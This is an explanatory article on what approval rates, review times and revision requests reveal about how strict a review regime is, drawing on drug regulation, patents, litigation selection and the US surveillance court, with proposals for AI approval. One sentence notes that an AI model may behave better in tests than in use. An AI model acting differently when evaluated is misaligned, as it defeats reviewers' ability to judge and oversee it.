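# What Approval Rates and Review Times Reveal About How Strict AI Approval Is

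## What an approval rate and a review time measure

In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new type of airliner before it enters service. Some AI systems now go through a similar review before release, conducted by a regulator, a government testing body or the developer itself, depending on the system and the country. An approval regime is any arrangement under which, by rule or custom, a product is not released until a reviewer has accepted it.

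Outsiders rarely see the review. Even *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for rigorous independent audits of leading AI companies, would let auditors and companies publish a summary or redacted version of the report, while boards, executives and sometimes regulators read it in full. Everyone else has to rely on how many applications pass, how long the decisions take and, if available, how often the reviewer asked for changes.

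Approval rates and review times are ambiguous evidence of strictness. Suppose a regime has a pass rate of 99%, meaning that it approves 99% of the applications it decides. The reviewers may not be checking very carefully. In the extreme case, the review is a rubber stamp, meaning that its outcome would be the same whatever the quality of the product. Or the applicants may know what the reviewer wants, spend years preparing for the review and submit only what they expect to pass. An outsider who knows only the pass rate cannot tell which explanation is correct.

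### Approval regulation

Political scientists use the narrower term "approval regulation" for the strongest kind of approval regime. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product before a further step, such as release, and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. The regulator can therefore both require tests and veto the next step, and each power supports the other. Because the firm needs the regulator's consent, it has to test the way the regulator wants. And because the regulator's standard is probably higher than the firm's own, the firm tests more than it otherwise would. On this account, most of the regime's cost comes before the decision, in the experiments, and presumably much of its effect does too.

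Plenty of regulation lacks one of the two powers. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the FDA largely inspects food and does not act as a gatekeeper for it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) says that AI audits "produce reports, not licenses," and they usually come without a veto.

The model also depends on certain conditions, which Carpenter and Ezell draw from the history of drug regulation. The regulator must be able to define the regulated product (a molecule, in the case of drugs) and identify the firms that make it. Tests must exist that measure the relevant risks, and the regulator must be able to confirm that they took place. It must also be hard for firms to develop and sell products without the regulator knowing. These conditions are easier to meet when the industry has few firms.

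Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, meets several of these conditions poorly. Anyone who fine-tunes a model or builds it into a larger system can change its risks, so it is unclear when a modified model counts as a new product. Researchers have measured liver damage from drugs for decades, but there are no agreed probabilities for the worst harms from AI, and a model may behave better in tests than in use. AI developers also face little oversight compared with American banks, which, Carpenter and Ezell note, answer to more than 60,000 government examiners. They consider enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles, though they expect that policy and better testing could ease both.

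Each of these gaps distorts the count of approvals. A modified model that nobody submits is missing from the pass rate, and a model whose dangers the tests miss is counted as an ordinary approval. The count also depends on when approval is required. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers approval at three points: before training, before a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and before it offers access through an online interface. One model could therefore receive three decisions.

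*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out an approval scheme for frontier models, based largely on the FAA's. The regulator and the firm write the list of requirements together during training, and the firm then runs an agreed set of experiments for each requirement. Most firms that reached the end of this process would probably pass, however demanding the list was.

### The standard, the detection rate and the power to refuse

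Stringency is how hard it is for an unsafe product to get approved, and it has three parts. The standard is the level of safety or quality a product must reach. The detection rate is the share of substandard products that the review stops or gets corrected. The power to refuse is whatever lets the reviewer enforce a rejection.

The detection rate and the standard for approval can vary separately. According to Carpenter and Ezell, European drug review was for a long time less strict than American review. European regulators accepted cheaper experiments that tracked fewer risks, and they let firms summarise their data instead of reporting it in full. Both practices lower the detection rate. The regulators also set a lower standard for approval. A pass rate would not have distinguished the effect of the lower standard from that of the lower detection rate.

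The American drug law of 1938 gave the FDA only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and the 1962 amendments extended this to 180 days, as *Certified Safe* recounts. The US patent office has even less power to refuse, because an applicant can amend an application and continue after an examiner's "final" rejection. IPKat's *Examining US patent examinations* (2009) describes a study of 9,960 applications, of which 1,833 became patents after receiving a final rejection.

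International comparisons can blur the distinction. The index in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes a criterion for whether approval, licensing or filing requirements apply to high-risk or frontier systems. A country can meet this criterion by requiring filings that no official has the power to reject, although the index also considers records of actual intervention.

### The arithmetic of a pass rate

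A reviewer can err by approving a product that is below the standard (a false approval) or by refusing one that meets it (a false refusal). In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting cite a prominent false approval, the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. They also count harmful delay as an error, and cite the late arrival in the United States of beta-blockers, a class of heart drug.

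Call a product unsafe if it is below the standard. Let b be the share of applications that are unsafe, d the detection rate and f the false refusal rate, that is, the share of safe applications that the reviewer refuses. For a single round of review, with a yes or a no at the end,

pass rate = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − d).

The first term is the share of applications that are safe and approved, and the second is the share that are unsafe and approved. The regime publishes the approval rate on the left, but that one number isn't enough to determine the three unknowns on the right.

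Suppose that 10 of 100 applications are unsafe, and that a careful reviewer refuses 80% of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones. On average, this reviewer approves 85.5 safe applications and 2 unsafe ones, an approval rate of 87.5%. A second reviewer reads nothing and refuses one application in eight at random. This reviewer also approves 87.5%, but on average 10% of the approved applications are unsafe, the same share as before review. If applicants improve so that only 2 in 100 applications are unsafe, the careful reviewer's approval rate rises to 93.5%, even though the reviewer works the same way.

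| Reviewer | Unsafe applications per 100 | Pass rate | Unsafe share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (d = 80%, f = 5%) | 10 | 87.5% | 2.3% |
| Random (refuses one in eight) | 10 | 87.5% | 10% |
| Careful (d = 80%, f = 5%) | 2 | 93.5% | 0.4% |
| Random (refuses one in eight) | 2 | 87.5% | 2% |

The random reviewer is a rubber stamp by the definition above, yet it refuses more applications in the last row than the careful reviewer does in the row before. A low pass rate therefore does not prove that the review was real.

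Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, where the share of people who test positive differs from the share who are ill. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review the standard correction, which rearranges the identity to solve for b. It requires knowing the test's error rates, and it fails completely when d equals f, because the results then carry no information about who is ill. Even with good data, the corrected estimate may be very imprecise. In their example, 5.3% of a group of pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimated share with HIV to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

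A pass rate does, however, limit how large d can be. In a single round the reviewer cannot have caught more unsafe applications than it refused, so d is at most the refusal rate divided by b. If an outsider has separate grounds for thinking that one application in ten is unsafe, a pass rate of 99% means that the reviewer stops at most a tenth of the unsafe ones. If only one in a hundred is unsafe, the same pass rate is compatible with perfect detection. The limit therefore depends on b, which reflects applicant selection, the effect of firms deciding what to submit, delay or withdraw based on what they expect the reviewer to do. A direct measurement of d would be more useful still, for instance from trials using products with known faults.

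Lemley and Sampat (2008), in *Examiner Characteristics and the Patent Grant Rate*, followed 9,960 patent applications from January 2001, a sample described by IPKat. By June 2008, 70.5% had become patents, applicants had abandoned 27.3%, and the rest were pending. Lemley and Sampat had already concluded from these figures that the patent office was not a "rubber stamp". But they could not say whether it granted too many patents or too few, since nobody knew how many of the applications deserved one. They could, however, compare examiners within the same technical field. The most experienced examiners granted patents about 12 percentage points more often than the newest, and they appeared to search less thoroughly for earlier inventions. This is fairly good evidence that d, f or both vary inside one office under one set of rules.

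Approval rates also differ between applicants. According to Patently-O's *Large Entities Achieve Double the Patent Allowance Rate of Micro Entities* (2026), large applicants succeed at twice the rate of those in the smallest category. Better inventions, better lawyers or friendlier treatment by the patent office would each produce that gap.

An approval rate also depends on which applications are counted. Carley and Hegde, in *What is the Probability of Receiving a U.S. Patent?*, tested the common belief that the patent office approves nearly everything. They found that 55.8% of 2.15 million applications became patents without the applicant filing a related follow-on application. The first-round pass rate, the share that a reviewer approves without sending anything back, was far lower. Patent Trademark Blog's *What is the utility patent probability of success?* reports a rate of 11.4% for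 applications filed between 1996 and 2005. Both figures are correct, so a critic and a defender of the office could each cite the one that supports their view.

An approval rate also depends on which date the analyst uses to group applications. Grouping them by month of filing shows how all the applications filed that month fared, but Crouch (2026) points out in *The Real-Time View* that this describes the office as it was some years ago. Grouping them by month of outcome shows changes sooner. In *The Third Way*, Crouch (2026) uses the date of the examiner's last action, which also removes the time applicants take to pay a fee or let a deadline lapse. If a regime's policy changes within months, only the faster measures would show the change in time to be useful.

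### What a long or short review can mean

Turnaround time is the time from submission to decision. A longer time naturally suggests stricter review, and a respectable theory supports that reading. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator that learns about a product's danger from noisy results. The harm observed by time t is X(t) = μt + σz(t), where μ is the true danger, z(t) is random noise and σ sets how strong the noise is. Because approval is hard to reverse, the regulator waits and gathers information until the benefit of approving exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of learning more.

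In the same model, a regulator is less uncertain about firms it knows well, so it approves their products sooner, even when their safety record is worse than the industry average. Fast approvals for large firms could therefore come from a regulator that the industry has captured, or from a neutral one that has dealt with those firms before. Carpenter argues that the observed times often cannot distinguish the two.

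Much of a long review may involve no scrutiny. A patent application can take three to four years, but the examiner spends an average of 18 hours on it, according to figures cited by Lemley and Sampat. With roughly 450,000 new applications filed a year, the rest of the time is mostly spent waiting in a queue or with the applicant. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, had a backlog and took an average of 333 days over national applications in January 2024, against a legal limit of 210, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Medicine approval times in Europe to be cut by almost 15%*. A backlog usually means there are too few staff for the number of applications, and short-staffed reviewers may well look less closely at each one.

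Applicants may also cause delays. The European Medicines Agency stops the clock while a company answers its questions, and in 2022 the average stopped time exceeded the average assessment time, according to Citeline's *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines*. The agency then became stricter about extensions, and their average length fell from 182 days in 2024 to 150 in the first half of 2025, as RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports. This would have shortened the total time even if the agency examined the drugs just as closely, so a review time is much more informative when the regulator reports its own time and the applicant's separately.

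Averages can mislead even when the split is available. When an office clears its oldest cases, their long waits raise the average review time just as new cases speed up. Ctgb's *Improvements in predictability and more capacity for new applications* (2025) mentions this distortion in Dutch pesticide reviews. Ctgb also offers only a limited number of application slots each year, and the wait for a slot is not counted if review time is measured from submission.

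Short reviews are just as hard to interpret, because the reviewer may have neglected the work or done it earlier. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes how American drug regulators deal with a company from development onwards, and AI Now Institute adds that FDA staff and the manufacturer agree on the outcomes that a trial will measure. The regulator therefore knows a good deal about the product before the application arrives. In a rolling review, it reads the data as they come in. The antiviral remdesivir had rolling reviews in 2020, and its approval was among the fastest for an anti-infective drug at six agencies, according to Clarivate, which counts approval time from submission. Delegated review also shortens the official review time, because the applicant's own staff, or a body that the applicant pays, does some of the checking for the regulator.

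Review times may also fall because the office has become more efficient. MHRA's *UK clinical trial approval times twice as fast with AI and reforms* (2025) reports that the average time to approve a clinical trial fell from 91 days to 41, and credits reforms and new digital platforms. That may be right, but less thorough reviews would also produce this drop.

### What revision requests add

A revision request is a reviewer's demand for new evidence, a changed product or narrower terms before approval. A product that is corrected and resubmitted eventually counts as an approval. Suppose the careful reviewer above sends back the 12.5 doubtful applications instead of refusing them, and every applicant fixes the fault and returns. The final pass rate is then 100%, and 2 in 100 products are unsafe. A reviewer who approves every application the first time also has a final pass rate of 100%, but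 10 in 100 products are unsafe. The two reviewers' first-round pass rates differ, at 87.5% and 100%.

The number of requests has the same weakness as the number of refusals, since a reviewer could send back one file in eight at random. It also depends partly on reviewers' habits. Lemley and Sampat cite work by Doug Lichtman, which found that whether patent applicants narrowed their claims depended heavily on which examiner they were assigned. So the content of the requests matters more than the count. A request for a missing signature is little evidence that a reviewer can detect problems, but one that leads to a new experiment or a withdrawn feature is hard to explain unless somebody read the file.

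Narrower terms need a further check because some of them apply only after approval. For example, the FDA can approve a drug on the condition that the company runs more trials. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 such commitments five years later.

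## How applicants' choices change the approval rate

The share of unsafe applications (b in the pass-rate identity above) depends partly on how strict applicants think the reviewer is. If a regulator raises its standard and the weakest applicants don't apply, the pass rate may hardly change.

### A worked example

Suppose companies develop 100 products, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100. The reviewer measures quality perfectly and approves everything at or above the standard. Each company estimates its product's quality with an error of up to 10 points either way, and every error in that range is equally likely. A company applies if it thinks it has at least an even chance of approval, which means its estimate is at or above the standard.

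Fifty companies apply when the standard is 50. On average, the reviewer approves 47.5 and refuses 2.5 that slightly overrated their systems, so the pass rate is 95%. When the standard is 70, 30 companies apply and the reviewer again refuses an average of 2.5, so the pass rate is about 92%. If every company had to apply, raising the standard from 50 to 70 would lower the pass rate from 50% to 30%.

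| Standard | Who applies | Applications per 100 products | Approvals | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every company | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 70 | Every company | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 50 | Those with at least an even chance | 50 | 47.5 | 95% |
| 70 | Those with at least an even chance | 30 | 27.5 | 92% |
| 50 | Those with at least a one-in-four chance | 55 | 49.4 | 90% |

More generally, if companies' estimates can be wrong by up to w points and the standard is K, the reviewer refuses w/4 applications out of 100 − K (as long as K is at least w points from either end of the scale). The pass rate is then

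pass rate = 1 − (w/4) / (100 − K).

If companies can misjudge their quality by 20 points instead of 10, the pass rates at the two standards are 90% and 83%. If they know their quality exactly, the pass rate is 100% at any standard. In this example, then, the pass rate mostly measures how well applicants can predict the decision.

The pass rate also depends on what an application costs. In the last row of the table, applying is cheap enough that companies try with only a one-in-four chance of passing. The pass rate falls from 95% to 90% even though the reviewer has not changed anything, and this drop is larger than the one from raising the standard by 20 points.

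### Carpenter and Ting's model

In practice, neither reviewers nor applicants see quality directly. In Carpenter and Ting's 2007 model, both sides are uncertain but the firm knows more. The firm starts with a private estimate of its product's quality, either high or low, and the regulator knows only how common each estimate is. In each of the first two periods, the firm can run a test, submit the product or withdraw it. In the third, it can only submit or withdraw. The tests are public, and each one either succeeds or fails. Once the firm submits, the regulator looks at the test record and accepts or rejects the product.

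An approved product of quality x is worth x to the firm and x − k to the regulator, so k is the lowest quality the regulator wants to approve. The firm pays for each test and for the submission. Carpenter and Ting set k so that a firm with a high estimate (a "strong" firm) becomes acceptable after one successful test, while a weak firm needs two.

The following example meets the model's conditions. Suppose a strong firm's starting information is equivalent to 4 successes in 10 earlier trials, and a weak firm's to 3 in 10. After one more success, their expected qualities are 5/11 (about 45%) and 4/11 (about 36%). Suppose also that 30% of firms are strong and that the regulator's minimum is 40.5%.

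If the regulator accepted every submission from firms with one success, all the weak firms among them would submit, and average quality would be 39.7%, below the regulator's minimum of 40.5%. If it rejected them all, no firm would submit at this stage. In equilibrium, the regulator rejects some submissions, and just enough weak firms submit that average quality is exactly 40.5%. This is why the average quality of approved products in the model is often exactly the regulator's minimum. The regulator can deter the worst products, but it can't separate those just below the standard from those just above it.

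The pass rate in this equilibrium is the rate that makes a weak firm indifferent between submitting now and testing again. In Carpenter and Ting's formula, it depends on the firm's costs and prospects but not on k. The table applies their formulas to the numbers above, with a cost of 0.005 per test. Costs are on the same scale as quality, so approval of a product with 40% quality is worth 0.4 to the firm.

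| Regulator's minimum | Cost of submitting | Weak firms that submit after one success | Pass rate of submissions after one success | False approvals per 100 of these submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40.5% | 0.2 | 68% | 75% | 41 |
| 41.5% | 0.2 | 44% | 75% | 33 |
| 41.5% | 0.3 | 44% | 93% | 40 |

The regulator is stricter in the second row than in the first. Fewer weak firms submit and false approvals fall, but the pass rate stays at 75%. The only change from the second row to the third is a higher cost of submitting. A weak firm now needs better odds before it will pay to submit, so the regulator can accept more applications without attracting extra weak firms. Some of the applications it accepts still come from weak firms, so false approvals rise with the pass rate.

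This result covers only small changes in the standard, because with these numbers k can vary in the model only between 40% and about 41.7%. It also describes only one equilibrium, and the same numbers make another possible in which no firm submits until it has tested twice.

The effect of testing costs depends on how long the firm has been testing. After a short period, false approvals are more common among firms that can test cheaply, which are usually the large ones. A weak firm with cheap tests is content to test again, so the regulator can accept more early submissions. After a long period, false approvals are more common among firms with expensive tests. A firm that kept paying for such tests after a failure probably believes in its product, so the regulator accepts more submissions from these firms.

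Carpenter and Ting tested these predictions on FDA data, using later events as signs of a false approval. For 196 drugs that the FDA approved between 1976 and 1985, they counted the lines of serious label changes recorded by Congress's audit office. For 1,071 drugs approved from 1984 onwards, they checked whether another highly developed country had withdrawn the drug (6.1% of the drugs) and whether the drug had failed to enter at least five such markets (2.9%). Among large firms whose drugs had long development times, the more experienced firms had fewer apparent errors, as predicted. The evidence for the opposite prediction, for short development times, was weaker, and the clearest support came from a sample of 18 drugs.

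Carpenter and Ting test the effect of submission costs using a 1992 law that made drug companies pay a fee with each application. They treat the law as lowering the overall cost of submission, because the fees funded faster reviews and delay costs a company far more than the fee. The model predicts that lower submission costs lead to fewer false approvals. All four of their estimates are in the predicted direction and two are statistically significant, but better methods of detecting hazards could have produced the same trend. The results therefore give some support to the model's predictions about errors, but the data can't test its implications for pass rates because they cover only approved drugs.

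### When weak applicants find it worth trying

An applicant with a useless product may still apply in the hope of passing by luck. If a trial costs C and approval is worth R, applying pays on average whenever the chance of passing by luck is greater than C/R. With a 5% chance, it pays if approval is worth more than 20 times the cost of the trial. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) warns that a regulator that ignores this calculation may receive too many weak applications. A low approval rate could then mean that approval is lucrative and trials are cheap.

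Recent work in statistics looks for rules that remove the incentive. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) describes rules under which the maker of an ineffective product can never expect to profit, even if it chooses when to stop the trial. In one version, the regulator grants rewards, such as access to part of the market, when the evidence reaches fixed levels. The evidence is measured so that an ineffective product has a probability of at most 1/a of ever reaching level a. A reward of r at that level is therefore worth at most r/a in expectation to its maker, and the regulator keeps the sum of these amounts below the cost of entry. Under a rule like this, most firms that apply should believe their products work, so a high pass rate would be unsurprising.

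An easier test can lead a regulator to refuse more good products. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models a regulator that announces how strong the statistical evidence must be. Firms then decide whether to apply and how large a trial to run. In one simulation, existing products work half the time and many new ones are only slightly better. When the regulator relaxes the test, makers of slightly better products start to apply, and many of these products fail, so refusals of good products rise. The total number of good products that miss approval still falls, because under the stricter test many of their makers never applied. A regulator that looked only at the applications it received would wrongly conclude that relaxing the test had kept more good products from being approved.

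Hossain and colleagues also fitted the model to rough public figures on drug costs and revenues. The usual threshold of 5% suited drugs with about the median revenue for their category. For a cancer drug with revenue of around $5 billion, a threshold between 10% and 20% would have deterred ineffective drugs equally well and lost fewer effective ones. The cost and revenue figures vary widely, so these thresholds are only illustrative, but they suggest that the applications missing from the count will often be for cheap drugs and drugs for rare diseases.

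### The dispute over court statistics

Legal scholars have argued about a similar problem for forty years. Many disputes settle before trial, and the parties settle based on what they expect the court to do. Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that plaintiffs would therefore win a roughly constant share of trials, whatever the legal standard.

In their model, each dispute has a position on a line, and the plaintiff wins if it lies beyond the point that represents the standard. Both sides estimate the position with some error. They go to trial if

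P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J,

where P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, C and S are the two sides' combined costs of trial and of settlement, and J is the damages.

*The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, a 2025 review by Klerman and Lee, illustrates why this favours close cases. A plaintiff who places the case exactly on the standard sees a 50% chance of winning. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation lower puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%. They disagree by 34 percentage points, so a trial is likely. If the plaintiff instead places the case two standard deviations below the standard, and the defendant's estimate is again one lower, they disagree by only about 2 points and will probably settle. Trials therefore cluster around the standard, wherever it is. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, the plaintiffs'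 win rate approaches 50%.

In an approval regime, only the applicant decides whether to go ahead, so selection tends to push the pass rate towards 100% rather than 50%. Either way, an outsider may not be able to infer the standard from the rate.

Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, replied that selection reduces changes in the win rate but doesn't eliminate them. Judges decide many cases on motions before trial, so Priest and Klein were wrong to infer that 99% of American cases settled because only 1% went to trial. According to the 2025 review, about two-thirds of cases settle in the United States, and in other countries the share is often 20% or lower. The parties must therefore predict outcomes much less accurately than Priest and Klein assumed, which makes selection weaker. Under conditions that Klerman and Lee consider plausible, a rule change that favours plaintiffs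 raises their win rate.

Gelbach wrote *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* as a working paper in 2013, then revised it to respond to this argument and published it in 2018. He calls the reply "unduly optimistic". He points out that a change in the law affects both who wins a given case and which cases go to trial, and the second effect can outweigh the first.

One of his examples has three equally common kinds of case, in which the plaintiff's chance of winning is low, medium or high. Only the defendant knows which kind it is. At first the plaintiff demands a large settlement, which only defendants in high cases accept. If the three chances are 20%, 50% and 80%, plaintiffs win 35% of trials. The law then shifts in plaintiffs' favour, and most of the low cases become medium ones. Because medium cases are now so common, a plaintiff does better to demand less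 and settle those too. Only the remaining low cases go to trial, and the win rate falls to 20%.

Klerman and Lee's conditions rule out cases like this, but Gelbach argues that nobody can tell whether the conditions hold in practice. For their version of Priest and Klein's model, Klerman and Lee assume that the distribution of case quality is log-concave. Student's t distribution with 50 degrees of freedom is not log-concave, but on a graph it looks almost identical to the normal distribution, which is. Case quality is also an abstraction that researchers cannot measure. Lee and Klerman (2016) themselves note in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* that in one version of the model, a shift in favour of plaintiffs may lower plaintiffs' win rate if the parties predict outcomes accurately enough.

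The 2025 review still concludes that the claim that win rates reveal nothing is false in many plausible settings, but it does not address Gelbach's objection. Its main evidence is a 1995 study of employment discrimination cases by Siegelman and Donohue, who expected workers to bring weaker cases in recessions, when new jobs are hard to find. Plaintiffs did win less often in recessions, so selection had not kept the win rate constant. However, the recessions changed the quality of the cases, not the legal standard, so a fall in the win rate need not mean that the courts have become stricter.

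Scholars now broadly agree that the cases reaching trial are not a random sample, and that the level of the win rate is a poor guide to the law. Gelbach seems to have the stronger argument, in theory, on whether a change in the win rate at least shows the direction of a change in the law. It often does, but an outsider usually can't check the conditions under which it does. Lahav and Siegelman (2019) describe a fall in plaintiffs' win rate in American federal courts that remains unexplained, and say that only the courts hold some of the data needed to explain it.

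### Comparisons that survive selection

Applicants can respond only to a standard they know about, so a sudden rule change shows the effect of a new standard before they adjust. Suppose the regulator in the worked example raises the standard from 50 to 70 without warning, after 50 companies have applied. It approves only 30 of them, so the approval rate drops from 95% to 60%. Once companies adjust, the rate rises to 92%. An outsider who compares the years before the change with the years after companies adjust finds a drop of 3 percentage points, but the applications already pending show a drop of 35.

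A sudden loosening of the standard is harder to detect because the pass rate is already near its ceiling. If the standard drops from 70 to 50, all 30 pending applications pass, and the pass rate rises only from 92% to 100% before it settles at 95%.

The 2025 review describes Klerman's study of private criminal prosecutions in the thirteenth century. The parties had been free to settle, but judges began to disregard settlements and take jury verdicts anyway. For a time the parties probably did not expect this, so verdicts exist for both settled and unsettled cases. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the unsettled cases and 37% in the settled ones. The closest equivalent in an approval regime would be to review some products that their makers had decided not to submit.

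Comparing pass rates before and after a rule change works only if applicants did not expect the change and could not react to it before the decision. If they knew in advance, some would have rushed to apply under the old rule. If they can withdraw, the pass rate may not reflect the change at all. In the example, 20 of the 50 companies would withdraw on hearing of the new standard, and the pass rate among the other 30 would be 92%. Approvals as a share of all 50 applications would be 55%, which does reflect the change. An outsider therefore needs the number of withdrawals and their dates.

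The number of submissions is still informative after applicants adjust. In the example, it falls from 50 to 30 per hundred products when the standard rises, while the pass rate barely changes. There is some evidence that real firms respond this way. Carpenter cites several studies to support the view that firms develop fewer drugs, and develop them more slowly, when a drug regulator becomes stricter. One of these studies found that the 1962 drug amendments, which required companies to show that a drug is effective as well as safe, reduced innovation more among small firms than among large ones.

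Lower investment or higher fees can also reduce submissions, so the number of submissions should be compared with the number of projects in development. This is possible for drugs because American authorities track them from an early stage. Carpenter and Ting had reliable development data on 16,723 drugs that had got beyond preclinical work, and companies had submitted 2,789 of them, or about one in six, to the FDA. The rest were abandoned or in limbo. Some of those would have failed under any standard, so the ratio alone is weak evidence of strictness, but a sharp change in it after a new rule would be good evidence that the rule had an effect. Where applicants show drafts to the reviewer and then change or withhold them, as happens at the US surveillance court, the count should start with the drafts.

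## The US surveillance court: 99 percent approved, a quarter revised

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether American agencies may wiretap or search people they suspect of spying or terrorism. Two offices count its decisions, one starting from the final application and the other from the draft, and get very different results. Auditors have also checked a sample of approved applications against the evidence behind them, a check outsiders can rarely make on an approval regime.

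Clarke's 2014 essay *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* reports that federal agencies sent the court 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012, and that the judges denied 11. Many journalists, legal scholars and members of Congress took this 99.97% approval rate as evidence that the court was a rubber stamp.

### From draft to order

Eleven federal district judges sit on the court and take turns on duty, a week at a time. The target does not know about the request, so only the government appears before the judge. To authorise surveillance, the judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the phone, account or place in question. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the government can then ask to renew it.

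Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, gives the fullest account of the process in his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* and an earlier letter enclosed with it. The government normally has to send a draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A court staff lawyer checks the draft against the statute, often phones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that lists any weaknesses. The judge forms a preliminary view, which the staff lawyer passes on to the government. The government can then add information, narrow the request, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged or drop it.

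The 99% figure covers only final applications. It excludes any draft the government drops because the judge would have refused it.

Clarke argues that applicant selection is enough to explain the approval rate, because the government has filed thousands of requests and hears the judge's view before it files the next one. He also finds similar rates wherever judges hear only the government. Between 1968 and 2012, judges approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps. In the year to September 2008 they approved 760 of 763 requests for search warrants that let the police delay telling the target.

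A critic could reply that judges rubber-stamp those requests too, an objection Clarke accepts as credible. His comparison makes it likely that one-sided proceedings generally produce high approval rates, but it can't show how carefully any of the judges read the requests.

### Walton's figure of 24.4%

In the summer of 2013 the court began to record how often its review changed a request. Walton reported that from July to September, 24.4% of the matters submitted ended with substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions. The count covered changes to the information the government provided and to the powers the court granted, but not corrections of typing errors. Walton believed the three months were typical, but he warned that most of the exchanges were informal, so it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

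Brenner (2013), in *The Data on FISA Warrants*, concluded that the court "bounces a quarter" of applications. Brenner is a former inspector general of the National Security Agency, one of the agencies that carry out this surveillance. His phrase is an overstatement, because a request would count towards the 24.4% even if the government only added a few facts and the judge then approved it.

Brenner also inferred that the surveillance court was tougher than the judges who rule on ordinary wiretaps, based on a comparison in one of Walton's footnotes. From 2008 to 2012, those judges refused only 5 of 13,593 applications, an approval rate of 99.96%, which was slightly higher than the surveillance court's rate for final applications. The inference is weak. Over the longer periods in Clarke's essay, the surveillance court has the higher rate, at 99.97% compared with 99.93% for wiretaps. Walton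 also notes that other federal courts handle wiretap requests through a similar exchange of drafts, so both rates probably leave out refused drafts. A useful comparison would need the share of wiretap applications that judges send back for changes, which Brenner points out is missing.

### Counting from the drafts

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* explains that a 2015 law, the USA FREEDOM Act, requires yearly figures on how many orders the court grants, modifies and denies. The office now counts a denial if the government drops a draft after learning that the court would not grant it. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court had denied 26 applications in full and 50 in part during 2017, after rejecting only 21 in the roughly 40 years before. Much of that increase probably came from the new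 way of counting.

For 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gave Congress both counts side by side. The table compares them with the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' count for 2024, for requests to conduct electronic surveillance or physical searches. (Across all types of request, the 2024 totals were 267 orders granted as proposed, 72 modified, 15 denied in part and none denied in full.)

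| Count | Decided | Granted as proposed | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, starting from drafts | 307 | 228 (74%) | 64 (21%) | 15 (5%) | 0 |
| 2025, starting from drafts | 257 | 157 (61%) | 82 (32%) | 15 (6%) | 3 (1%) |
| 2025, final applications for electronic surveillance | 250 | 242 (97%) | 8 (3%) | none reported | 0 |

In 2025 the court approved every final application for electronic surveillance, but it granted only 61% of requests as the government first proposed them. The government filed 254 final applications, three fewer than it had proposed, so the three full denials were probably proposals that it never filed as final applications.

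The share of modified orders rose from 21% in 2024 to 32% in 2025. The judges may have become stricter, the drafts may have got worse, or the mix of cases may have changed as the number of requests fell by about a sixth. James Boasberg, a former presiding judge of the court, said in March 2026 that about 20% of applications have to be modified before approval (Swift, 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*). That is close to the 2024 figure but well below the 2025 one.

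None of these later figures is directly comparable with Walton's. The Administrative Office counts only changes to the government's proposed order, such as a shorter duration, a new duty to report back, a different description of the target or stricter rules for handling the information collected. If a judge's questions lead the government only to add facts supporting probable cause, the office counts the order as granted without modification. Walton's measure included such cases, so it would probably have given a figure above 21% for 2024.

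By either measure, the court is not a rubber stamp. Boasberg gives specific examples of what judges ask, such as how the government knows that the target, "as opposed to his wife", will use a computer, or that a contact was not innocent.

### What the auditors found

The judges read what the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Justice Department choose to tell them, and they rely on the government's declaration that the facts are sound. In 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded the next year with the Woods Procedures, which are meant to make every application "scrupulously accurate". The case agent must keep a "Woods File" containing a document to support each factual statement in the application. A supervisor checks the file, and the agent and supervisor both sign a form.

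In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on four applications to monitor one American during Crossfire Hurricane, the FBI's investigation of links between Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia. The court had approved all four, though each contained significant errors or omissions. For example, the FBI overstated the reliability of an important source, and the agent who handled that source said he would not have approved the description if he had seen it. The Justice Department later conceded that at least two of the applications lacked enough evidence for probable cause, which makes them false approvals by its own account.

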